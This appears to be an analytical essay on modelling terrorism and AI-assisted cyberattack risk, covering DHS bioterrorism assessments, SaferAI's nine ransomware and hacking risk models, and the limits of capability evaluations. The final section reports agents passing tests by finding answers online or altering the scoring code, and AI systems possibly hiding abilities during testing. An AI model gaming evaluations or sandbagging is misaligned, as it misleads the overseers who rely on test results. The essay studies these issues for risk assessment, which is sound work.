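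The ranking came from an event tree. According to the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the tree's stages included how often terrorists would start an attack, which target and agent they would choose, and whether anyone would detect the release. Dozens of experts on biological weapons supplied the probabilities, treating the terrorists' decisions as chance events, like an earthquake or a reactor failure. Separate simulations estimated the casualties, and DHS reported each agent's risk as a share of the total.

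DHS had asked the National Research Council to review the work, and a committee convened in August 2006. Its interim report warned that nobody had developed event trees to represent intelligent adversaries. The final report, in 2008, recommended that DHS not base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. The committee's main objection was that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

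Parnell and his co-authors, all members of the committee, illustrate the objection with the attacks of September 11, 2001. Beforehand, experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as the target and planes as the weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The example isn't quite fair, because an event tree adds up the risk over all its branches, and a small figure for one plot among thousands could be correct. The two-route problem is a better objection. The experts' probabilities stay fixed when the defences change, so the event tree can't show that guarding one city sends the attackers to another.

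The committee also thought the assessment was too complicated for the available evidence. Experts had to give a whole distribution for each probability, although the average alone would have produced the same analysis. The epidemic simulations needed data that didn't exist. The committee wanted to drop the stage for repeat attacks, because every assumption would change after the first attack. It objected to reporting risk as a share of the total, since readers could tell that one pathogen was twice as risky as another but not whether either threatened ten people or ten million.

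### What the committee recommended instead

The chapter on remedies in the National Research Council's review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, offers three ways to calculate the attacker's choice. The simplest is a decision tree. It keeps much of the original event tree, but wherever the terrorists make a decision, the analyst selects the branch with the highest expected damage. Events the terrorists can't control, including American countermeasures, keep their probabilities. After a change in defences, the analyst updates these probabilities and runs the calculation again.

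Another approach has three moves. The defender buys a set of defences *d*, the attacker sees them and picks an attack *a*, and the defender then responds with whatever mitigation *m* the earlier purchases allow. If D is the expected damage and M is the amount that mitigation prevents, the defender has to solve:

min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *m* of [D(*d*, *a*) − M(*d*, *a*, *m*)]

In the committee's example, the government can buy 100 million doses of one of two anthrax vaccines. The attacker takes the purchase into account, and after an attack the government can hand out only the vaccine it bought. The committee acknowledged that this method is very conservative, because the defender prepares for the worst attack.

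The third proposal was a game-theoretic analysis with randomised consequences, though nobody yet knew how long it would take to compute for a realistic problem. The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists. It thought red teaming was a fairly cheap way to find overlooked attacks but would not help divide a budget between defences.

The committee argued that if terrorists want something other than maximum damage, the defender does better than expected. A given set of defences would indeed suffer less damage than expected, but it may still be a poor choice. A government could spend its whole budget defending against the deadliest pathogen while the actual attackers prefer one that is easier to obtain.

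### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised a simpler formula used in protecting American infrastructure, which multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and the resulting loss. One of his objections was that the formula leaves out correlations between the three terms, which can reverse a ranking of risks.

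Suppose two hospitals would each lose $1 million in a successful attack. The first is behind on software updates half the time. When it is behind, it faces a 50% chance of attack and an 80% chance that an attack succeeds. When it is up to date, those chances are 10% and 20%. The second hospital always faces a 30% chance of attack and a 60% chance that an attack succeeds.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
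|---|---|---|
| Average threat × average vulnerability × loss | 0.3 × 0.5 × $1 million = $150,000 | 0.3 × 0.6 × $1 million = $180,000 |
| Actual expected loss | $210,000 | $180,000 |

The formula gives the second hospital priority for help, but the first hospital loses more because criminals attack it when it is weak. Measuring the averages more accurately wouldn't fix this. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox saw two-level optimisation as a useful alternative. In this method, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing a defence.

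### The case for probabilities

DHS (2008) disputed the review in a reply to the committee's January draft. It had polled risk analysts and reported that experts disagreed about whether event trees and elicited probabilities were unsuitable for modelling terrorism. It said the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered the terrorists' goals and decision-making. A simpler analysis run in parallel had confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. DHS also complained that the committee had reviewed the wrong epidemic simulation, one proposed for the 2008 assessment.

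DHS's best argument was that an attacker can't choose the most damaging option without knowing which one it is. DHS pointed out that even the US government, after a decade of work on simulations, couldn't always predict the consequences of a biological attack. An analyst would therefore need to know what the terrorists *expected* each option to achieve, and no such data existed.

That seems right, and it weakens the two-route example too, since few criminals could tell a 40% chance from a 35% one. The argument about expert judgement is less convincing. Someone who knows a terrorist group well may estimate accurately what it would do against today's defences, but the estimate goes out of date once the government changes them. To compare ten possible defences, DHS would have to ask its experts for ten sets of probabilities. DHS did say it would adopt the review's credible and substantiated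 recommendations in later assessments.

### Whether attackers would use AI at all

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that cyber evaluations leave out whether attackers would choose to use frontier AI and how much harm would follow. They propose that an analyst first name a specific misuse, then estimate how often it would happen and how much harm it would do. Frequency depends partly on the AI model's abilities and partly on whether attackers adopt it. They are more likely to adopt a tool that cuts their costs, lets them reach many more victims, needs little expertise or helps them evade defences. The harm depends on who the attackers are, whether the tool makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who previously lacked the skill.

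Phishing appears to meet all four conditions for adoption. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. An industry group saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what limited phishing, though they allow that adoption may just be gradual. Their inference is plausible, but a count of attacks doesn't show how many worked or how much they cost. Criminals could have used AI to write more convincing emails without sending more of them.

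Lukošiūtė and Swanda also carried out a case study of AI models as assistants to human hackers. They used a standard catalogue of attack techniques to write 100 requests for routine technical help an attacker might want, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The AI models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate, because the help sped up known techniques without allowing attacks on a much larger scale, and a complete novice still couldn't carry out a whole attack.

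"Moderate" is a judgement that isn't based on a calculation, and the study didn't measure how well the same attackers would do with a search engine. The AI models it tested are also out of date. Lukošiūtė and Swanda said they might worry more if an open-weight AI model without safeguards became far more accurate, or if someone automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. They also considered the objection that evaluators should test widely as an early warning, because nobody can predict which abilities attackers will adopt, and replied that researchers still have to set priorities. Wide testing seems compatible with a separate estimate of which abilities attackers will adopt, as long as nobody presents the test scores as a measure of risk.

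Modellers could use costs to predict whether criminals will adopt AI, rather than assuming that they will. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an analysis by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, which found that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could do. An analyst could compare such savings with a criminal group's other expenses to predict whether it would switch to AI. If writing emails accounts for 2% of a phishing operation's costs, even free emails would reduce the total by only 2%.

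### Three kinds of evidence about misuse

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides evidence about malicious use into plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility is whether an AI system can do the harmful task at all. Testers try to get one success, often by red teaming. A failure is hard to interpret, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have produced a success. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, so that misuse may count as plausible when a system comes close to succeeding.

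Performance covers how well, cheaply and reliably the AI system does the task compared with the alternatives. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise didn't test whether the students could have done as well with Google. Field experiments can get closer to real conditions. In one, researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, and those written by AI got replies only slightly less often than those written by people. The letters were a harmless stand-in for a campaign to fake public opinion, but nobody could ethically run a similar trial with a biological weapon.

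Observed use shows who attackers are, what they choose to do, and how often they do it. Forecasts of these things can be badly wrong. In the 1980s, American analysts feared that publishing the source code for encryption would let the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Records of misuse can also mislead, because attackers who avoid detection may differ from those who get caught, and people who ignored one AI system may adopt the next. Analysts should be most careful when an AI system performs strongly but few attackers are seen using it. Attackers may not need the system, or they may not have started using it yet, and these explanations imply very different risks for the next year.

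### How responses change an estimate

An analyst who gets adoption right can still go wrong by assuming that everyone's behaviour stays the same afterwards. Jackson and colleagues note that attackers and defenders respond to each other during a single attack, which may last for weeks, and also change their practices from month to month. The earlier estimate of $10 million a year, from 200 attempts with a 5% chance of success each, accounts for neither kind of change.

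This estimate is usually too high because defenders also use AI. If AI helps hospitals find and fix their weaknesses, and an attack's chance of success falls to 3%, the expected loss is $6 million. An uplift estimate that counts only attackers' use of AI has the same bias. The correction will be smaller if only rich hospitals improve their defences, because attackers can target poor ones instead.

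Profitable attacks have the opposite effect. A successful gang can hire people and buy better tools, and others may copy it. Suppose every success leads to four more attempts. The original 200 attempts grow to 200 ÷ (1 − 4 × 0.05) = 250, and the expected loss rises to $12.5 million. This feedback also increases uplift. If AI raises the chance of success to 7.3%, the uplift is about $8 million instead of $4.6 million. Such growth can't continue forever, so the analyst has to decide what stops it.

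Falling returns to attackers could make a static estimate of losses too high. As more gangs compete, they run out of easy victims, and victims who have seen many attacks may refuse to pay. If AI draws in another 100 actors but half of them give up because the money is poor, the loss is $15 million instead of the estimated $20 million. The loss falls because there are fewer attempts, but each attempt may do as much damage as before, since a hospital that refuses to pay still loses the use of its records. If AI makes attempts almost free, gangs might even respond to smaller ransoms by attacking more hospitals.

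### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Data it needs | What is hardest to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Game between attacker and defender | Each side's options and limits, the damage for every pairing, the attacker's aims | What attackers believe each option would achieve |
| Simulated agents | Rules for how different attackers and defenders learn, copy each other and give up | Records detailed enough to check the rules |
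| Frequent revision | New incidents, test results and expert estimates for every update | Prompt reports of attacks, and staff to analyse them |

A game-theoretic model suits decisions about safeguards because it can predict how attackers would respond to a defence that nobody has installed yet. The National Research Council's committee thought much of the data for such a model was obtainable, since DHS was already asking its experts about terrorists' money and technology. DHS's objection about what attackers believe applies here too, but an analyst can partly answer it by checking whether the best defence stays the same under several plausible sets of beliefs.

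Simulated agents can represent all three of the responses above, including gangs that grow after a success or quit when profits fall, but they need the most data. Jackson and colleagues warn that adding such responses to a risk model greatly increases the number of quantities to estimate. Going from five quantities to ten raises the number of possible pairwise correlations from ten to 45. With few records to constrain these estimates, a simulation could produce almost any result its designer expected.

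Frequent revision requires the least theory about behaviour. The analyst keeps a simple risk model and updates its numbers as the world changes. But the analyst can account for a change in tactics only after it has happened, so this approach can't show in advance what effect a new safeguard would have. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also doubted that risk modellers and evaluators had the resources to keep up.

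A developer could begin with a very small game and revise it often. For each proposed safeguard, it would calculate the risk first as if attackers kept to their present route, then as if they switched to the next best one. The second calculation needs an estimate of how well the other route works. If that route is an open-weight AI model, the developer can partly estimate this by downloading the model and running the same tests on it.

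## From benchmark scores to yearly damage: nine cyberattack risk models

After testing an open-weight AI model, a developer still has to turn the scores into an estimate of damage. The fullest published attempt to do this is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI. It contains nine risk models of cyberattacks, in which the expected damage per year depends on an AI model's scores on two hacking benchmarks.

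Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) think current safety frameworks leave out an estimate of the risk itself. Without one, a developer that adds safeguards when an AI model crosses a capability threshold can't tell how much they reduce the risk or whether the reduction is enough. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes their general method for making such estimates. They have so far tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, but they believe it would also suit biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

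### Choosing the attacks

The researchers defined each scenario by an actor, a target and a method of attack. They classified actors on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, ranging from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Their lists allowed 560 combinations. They narrowed these to nine by favouring attacks that have been common in the past, dropping implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and removing near-duplicates.

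| | Attackers | Method | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Fraudulent emails and altered invoices | Small firms, regional banks |
| 2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords | Clinics, law firms, schools |
| 3 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing passwords and selling them to other criminals | Small and medium-sized companies |
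| 4 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Banks, shops, telecoms companies |
| 5 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware | Small and medium-sized companies |
| 6 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware | Large companies |
| 7 | A leading state or similar institution | Sabotage | A regional electricity company |
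| 8 | A leading state or similar institution | Sabotage | A large electricity company |
| 9 | A top state's best cyber unit | Espionage | A large weapons contractor |

The researchers paired the two ransomware scenarios, and also the two on electricity companies, to see whether AI helps attackers move up to bigger victims. They measured all harm in dollars, including harm from sabotage that might also injure people.

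The researchers also kept only the scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably. This is reasonable for studying the attacks that matter most, but it makes the nine scenarios an unrepresentative sample of cybercrime. If most of them show uplift, that is partly because of this selection. The nine also don't add up to the total risk from AI-assisted hacking, because the researchers had to narrow each scenario to make it possible to estimate.

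### Four factors and a chain of steps

Each risk model multiplies the same four quantities as the earlier $10 million example: actors, attempts per actor per year, chance of success and damage per success. The chance of success gets the most detail. The researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. They included a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. If an attack has *n* steps and sᵢ means that step *i* succeeds, then:

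P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each term is the chance that a step succeeds once all the earlier ones have. This formula is exact and doesn't assume that the steps are independent. The researchers asked experts to consider only whether the previous step had succeeded, which gives the same result if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones.

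In the risk model for ransomware against smaller companies, attackers without AI have a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running their software once inside, a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, a 65% chance of spreading through the network and an 80% chance of locking the files:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 ≈ 0.11

About one attack in nine gets that far, or slightly fewer after allowing for other steps that nearly always work. Roughly 30% of victims then pay. If AI raised each of the five chances behind the one-in-nine figure by a tenth, for example from 60% to 66%, their product would rise by 61%, to almost 18%. A test of any one step could easily miss a one-tenth improvement.

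The chain simplifies real attacks in two ways that probably matter. Every step either works or fails, so a gang that gets in but leaves traces counts the same as one that gets in cleanly, although the first is more likely to get caught later. Each tactic also has a single probability, even if the attackers use it several times, so an expert estimating how often a gang manages to spread through a network has to imagine every move it might make and combine them in her head.

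### The damage without AI

To calculate uplift, the researchers first built a baseline from police reports, security companies' statistics and past cases. For example, to estimate how many gangs carry out the ransomware attack on smaller companies, they began with about 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger group and give it a share of the takings. They assumed that about 200 of these are gangs of ten or so people, that 40% of those gangs target companies of the right size, that 40% of that group both steal and lock the data, and that 29% of those get in through a flaw in the victim's software. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

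The number of attempts per gang was harder to estimate. A calculation from working hours suggested a ceiling of about 150 a year, while past attacks suggested 350. The researchers settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. One published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 works out to about 160,000 for every criminal involved. That count may be so high because it included each fraudulent email or automated scan.

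The two best guesses multiply to 2,000 attempts a year. The low ends multiply to 75 and the high ends to 20,000, about 270 times as many. Neither extreme is likely, since both estimates would have to be badly wrong in the same direction, but the baseline is clearly very uncertain even before accounting for AI. Better arithmetic wouldn't reduce that uncertainty much, because criminals mostly publicise their successes, and victims often hide attacks or never notice them.

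AI may also have helped some of the baseline attackers. Murray and colleagues assume that any AI available to those attackers couldn't solve even the easiest of the benchmark tasks used in the models. They point out that most of their records predate widespread use of AI by criminals, and that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of one of the benchmarks in May 2024. But that is five of the 40 tasks, so some of the criminals in the later records could have had useful help. If they did, the baseline is slightly too high and the uplift slightly too low.

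One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report testing this kind of review. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer, and someone who can spot a planted error may still accept an honest estimate that is wrong by a factor of two. The researchers acknowledge that giving experts a finished risk model may pull their opinions towards its numbers.

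### Two benchmarks as risk indicators

The researchers then needed measurable quantities, called risk indicators, to estimate how far AI would change each factor. They considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the questions were multiple-choice or another AI model marked the answers. They chose Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them.

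Each factor in a risk model depends on one of the two benchmarks. For each of five tasks of increasing difficulty, experts estimate the factor, assuming that attackers have full use of an AI model that can reliably solve that task but none harder. Once they have done this for every factor, a developer can look up the expected damage for any score without asking the experts again. Human trials and red-teaming give richer evidence, but they cost more and apply only to the AI model under test.

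The lookup relies on ranking tasks by difficulty, but AI models don't solve them in that order. When the researchers set the BountyBench level for late 2025, the best agent they knew of had found five flaws. In their ranking of 47 tasks, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve the first 14 tasks. It had solved two of those 14 and three much harder ones. The experts' estimates therefore describe a hypothetical model with more consistent abilities than the real agent. The researchers call the procedure imperfect and also think it probably understates what the best AI could do at the time, because nobody had published BountyBench results for newer models.

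A bigger problem is that neither benchmark tests whether an AI model can deceive somebody or negotiate a ransom, so the estimates for those steps are extrapolated from hacking tasks. In the human study, many experts said they found it hard to use a benchmark task to estimate the chance that a victim pays.

The lookup also has a ceiling, because once an AI model solves the hardest task in the set, a better model gets the same damage estimate. The researchers chose benchmarks with room for improvement, but that room was already disappearing in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks its developer ran. Their "state of the art" is from late 2025 and is now out of date, since it predates the improvement UK AISI reported on multi-step attack simulations, which neither benchmark includes. SaferAI thinks relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the approach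 and is working on adding other indicators, including simulated networks and incident records.

### Nine people and five personas

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The researchers used an expert elicitation procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first worked alone, giving a best guess for every question, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage for how confident they were that the truth lay within that range. The group then met online, where experienced forecasters led a discussion of the disagreements, and afterwards everyone answered again.

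For a single scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. SaferAI says the process took eight weeks and cost $10,000. Human experts therefore estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on smaller companies.

Some of them argued that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is getting a ransomware group to accept you, which AI might not change. One well-known group, for example, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could do without a group by reusing old ransomware code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. They also disagreed about how often gangs would attack. AI could take over much of the slow technical work, but a gang might not want the attention that many more attacks would bring.

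The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. The gap widened as the imagined AI became more capable. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same value at every level of capability. In a group of nine, each person's answer makes up a ninth of the final result, so one such slip could change it noticeably.

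For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts, including a network defender with ten years' experience, a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The researchers gave the ransomware scenario to both human and simulated experts, so the two groups' estimates can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. A gap that large can arise when estimates are multiplied. If two quantities are each 70% lower than the human estimates, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the human figure, or about eleven times smaller.

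This doesn't show which group was right. Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated totals are too low, but their only evidence is the nine people's estimates, which nobody has checked against real attacks either. The human results also depended heavily on a few extreme possibilities, with more than three-quarters of the outcomes in their distribution falling below its average.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than people did. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because all five personas ran on the same AI model and could share its mistakes. Sometimes they predicted less damage from an AI model that could solve a harder task in addition to all the easier ones, which shouldn't happen. An earlier check by SaferAI found that simulated estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. This result is hard to interpret, because a method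 that matches only one group could be no better than either.

### From separate estimates to a distribution

A small version shows how the estimates combine. Suppose there are 100 actors who each make 4 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and a success does $250,000 of damage:

100 × 4 × 0.05 × $250,000 = $5 million a year

Now suppose AI raises each of the four factors by 30%. The damage is then $5 million × 1.3⁴, or about $14.3 million, so four modest increases nearly triple the loss. If each factor could instead rise by anywhere from 0% to 70%, the damage could range from $5 million to $5 million × 1.7⁴, or about $42 million.

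That range gives no idea which totals are likely. SaferAI therefore used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the uncertain inputs, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a curve showing how plausible every value is. For quantities, they used a curve called the PERT distribution. If its lowest value is *a*, its most likely value *m* and its highest value *b*, the average is:

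(a + 4m + b) / 6

A multiplier with a minimum of 1.0, a most likely value of 1.3 and a maximum of 1.7 averages about 1.32. If the simulation draws the four multipliers separately, the average damage is about $15 million, and about 90% of results fall between $11 million and $20 million. Totals near $5 million or $42 million almost never occur, because all four multipliers would have to be near the same extreme at once.

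For each draw, SaferAI's version picks one expert at random and takes all the factors from that person's curves. Averaging the experts first would have hidden their disagreements. If one expert expects little uplift anywhere and another expects a lot everywhere, the final distribution includes both views.

This distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the *average* yearly damage, not how much the damage might vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues say in the methodology paper that the approach can support claims such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage, which is easy to misread as a forecast of bad years. But they also explain that their estimates capture only uncertainty about the average and probably understate the risk when rare attacks do most of the damage. They recommend modelling such extremes separately, which would be necessary to produce a risk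 curve like Kaplan and Garrick's.

### Ten parameters and 45 pairs

The range from $11 million to $20 million is fairly narrow because the draws are independent. When one multiplier is unusually high, the others are usually close to average, which keeps the total from being as extreme. Independence is a doubtful assumption for AI, because an AI model that is better than expected at getting into networks will probably also be better than expected at spreading through them. If all four multipliers rose and fell together, the same estimates would give a range from about $7 million to $28 million.

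SaferAI's method includes some of this dependence. Each draw takes every factor from the same expert, which preserves the difference between experts who are generally worried and those who aren't. Several factors also use the same AI capability, which links them. But after picking an expert and a capability level, the simulation draws each factor independently.

Experts estimate ten parameters in the ransomware risk model, and any of the 45 pairs among them might be related. The researchers could have described these relationships with a copula, a mathematical function that joins separate distributions while leaving each one unchanged. They decided not to because someone would have had to estimate the additional parameters. The nine experts had already given 50 answers per round and would probably have found a correlation much harder to judge than a probability, and poor guesses could have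 made the result worse.

Some relationships change the average as well as widen the range. Murray and colleagues give the example of the number of actors, which you'd expect to rise as success becomes more likely, but their risk models leave this relationship out. If AI improves the odds of success and the better odds attract newcomers, an expert who considers the two factors separately may count only the improved odds.

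Of the 45 pairs of factors, an analyst could ask experts about only the two or three most likely to matter, such as success and the number of actors. For the rest, she could run the simulation twice, once with independent draws and once with factors that move together. If both runs lead to the same decision, the missing correlations don't matter much.

### What the nine risk models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at its late-2025 level raised the estimated damage above the baseline. The largest relative increase was in the amateur email fraud scenario, where the simulated experts thought AI could already write convincing personal messages and gather information about victims. That is plausible, but the two hacking benchmarks fit this scenario badly, so the estimate depends more on Claude Sonnet 4.5's general knowledge than on the benchmark scores. At the highest level, where AI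 solves the hardest tasks chosen from both benchmarks, the estimated damage was much higher than at the late-2025 level.

The researchers also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change. Since the factors multiply, they compared logarithms. If AI doubled the number of actors and raised the chance of success by 20%, the contributions would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18, so the number of actors would account for 79% of the increase. No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts predicted that gangs would limit their attacks to avoid the police. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and the researchers found no clear sign that it would let ransomware gangs move up to larger companies.

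In two scenarios, espionage by a top state and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the danger. One reason the simulated experts gave was that AI tools could slow down or mislead attackers who were already very good. Murray and colleagues think this explains only part of the result, and that the rest comes from the simulated experts' tendency to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

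When an estimate's range narrows, its average can fall even if its most likely value rises. Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 100. By the PERT formula, the average is (1 + 40 + 100) / 6 = 23.5. A simulated expert then predicts that AI will raise the most likely number to 12, with a range from 5 to 20. The new average is (5 + 48 + 20) / 6 ≈ 12.2. Although the expert predicted more attackers, the average almost halves because the maximum has dropped from 100 to 20.

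The same thing happened to individual factors in several other scenarios, but increases in other factors were large enough to hide it. So the method may understate uplift even in scenarios where the results show some. A simple fix would be to ask experts how much AI multiplies the baseline, then apply that multiplier to the whole baseline distribution, including its high end.

Other assumptions push the estimates up. The researchers assume that all the attackers in a scenario can use the AI without restriction and that defences stay as they are. In the small example, AI added $9.3 million to the yearly damage. If safeguards kept half of the attackers from using it, roughly half of that increase would disappear. The researchers suggest adding the chance that an attacker gets access as another factor, but they left it out because determined users can still get around the safeguards on leading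 AI models.

SaferAI published the nine risk models without checking them against records of real attacks, and its researchers advise against using the numbers to make decisions. They think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to tackle first, but this seems too generous for comparisons between scenarios. In the one scenario that people also estimated, the simulated experts matched them on probabilities but gave lower estimates of quantities. If that pattern holds in the other eight, a scenario in which AI mainly increases the number of criminals will look safer than one in which it mainly raises existing criminals' chances of success. Comparisons within the scenario that people estimated are better supported, though they depend on nine people.

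### Narrow questions or one broad one

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this decomposition improves the final estimate. He would instead describe an AI model in detail to cybersecurity experts and ask them how much damage it would do in a year. They could still explain their reasoning and do any calculations they liked, which would help others check the answer. He expects their direct judgement to be more accurate than a product of many narrow estimates.

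One of Roger's reasons is that he thinks benchmark scores are not very informative about the likely effect of an AI model such as Claude Mythos Preview, while an expert could take account of everything else known about it. He is more concerned about what the multiplication leaves out, such as the way attackers and defenders respond to profits and losses. Governments might step in if the damage became severe. AI could make new kinds of attack possible, or help companies find flaws in their own software faster than they can install the fixes. Roger thinks any of these could change the total a great deal, and that a risk model that omits one of them to keep its procedure clear will be less accurate than an expert who considers it.

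SaferAI's researchers replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier to reason about and easier for groups to agree on. They also cited studies from 1988 to 1996, which a standard textbook on elicitation treats as evidence that breaking a question down improves the answers. They acknowledged that these studies are old and might not apply to AI, and they weren't sure whether combining better narrow estimates produces a better overall estimate.

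Roger didn't accept agreement on individual steps as an argument, because experts who agree on every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps combine. Combining the steps with the organisers' own risk model would then hide that disagreement. The researchers answered that experts who hear a broad question may be imagining different attacks, so their totals might differ because of a misunderstanding. A narrow question at least gets them all to estimate the same thing.

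The methodology paper is less one-sided than this reply. In it, Murray and colleagues write that experts answering a broad question can draw on knowledge that no list of steps would include. They also warn that experts answering narrow questions may each have a different mechanism in mind, so the combined estimates do not describe a coherent attack. It seems experts could misunderstand either kind of question.

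SaferAI has a better argument, which is that narrow estimates are more useful than a total alone. A company can't tell from a total of $14.3 million whether to spend its money on keeping attackers out or on recovering quickly from attacks. With separate estimates, an analyst can work out which factors drive the increase, and a critic can object to a particular number. Someone who thinks 10 ransomware gangs is far too low can change it to 30, which triples the estimated damage. If experts instead gave a total and said what they thought drove the risk, it would be harder to check whether their explanation fit the total.

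Roger seems right about the total. The arguments in the human study were largely about gangs' reputations, police attention and companies' willingness to pay, and a cybersecurity expert can consider these together more easily than a chain of probabilities can represent them. But nobody has compared the two methods on AI-assisted attacks, so this is a judgement about plausibility. Direct estimates also have weaknesses. An expert may estimate worldwide damage without a clear idea of how many gangs there are, and readers couldn't tell this from the figure.

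The researchers would like to use both methods and adjust the detailed risk models where the results differ, but they lacked the money and the experts' time. A small version might need little of either. After the 50 narrow questions, each expert could estimate the total damage directly, before seeing the total calculated from their answers. If an expert said $8 million and the product of her narrow estimates was $14.3 million, the organisers could ask her why they differ. She might have allowed for something the risk model leaves out, such as better defences, or she might decide that one of her narrow estimates was too high.

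## What capability tests and human trials can establish

SaferAI's cyberattack risk models use benchmark scores to estimate damage, so their estimates depend on the scores reflecting what an AI model can really do. This matters more when the model fails a test than when it passes. A pass shows that the model has an ability under the conditions of the test. Developers usually want to report a fail because it supports a claim of safety, but that claim requires several more assumptions.

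### Passes and fails

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually test for dangerous abilities. Evaluators list the ways an AI system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that are safer to test, and try to get the AI model to do them. If it can't, the developer treats it as safe to release.

This conclusion holds only if the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm, the harm requires the ability that the proxy task tests, and the evaluators have seen the AI model's best performance. The second assumption is easy to miss. For example, an autonomous attack may require the skills tested by the hacking exercises that gpt-oss failed, but a gang that defrauds people by email may not need them.

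Testing an AI model at its best is also hard. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a companion paper, describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Another team improved the scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around the model, and the same model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Using the 5% as an upper limit would have understated the model's success rate by a factor of 20.

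Barnett and Thiergart think it is easier to rule out misuse than harm from AI systems acting on their own. To rule out misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, and developers can give them advantages, such as a version of the model that never refuses requests. Publishing the weights removes most of these advantages. If an AI system might act on its own, evaluators have no human attacker to outperform, and the system could use abilities that nobody has found or hide its abilities during a test.

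They are more confident about passes, which they say conclusively establish that an ability is present, but this seems too strong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which agents passed by finding the answers online or by changing the code that scored them. Evaluators can usually catch this by reading the log, the record of everything the agent did. A log can also expose a false fail, such as one caused by a broken tool or a refusal scored as inability. On a benchmark of airline customer service, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the reliability of leading agents to be underestimated by nearly 50%. But a log of a failed attempt can't show what the agent would have done with better tools.

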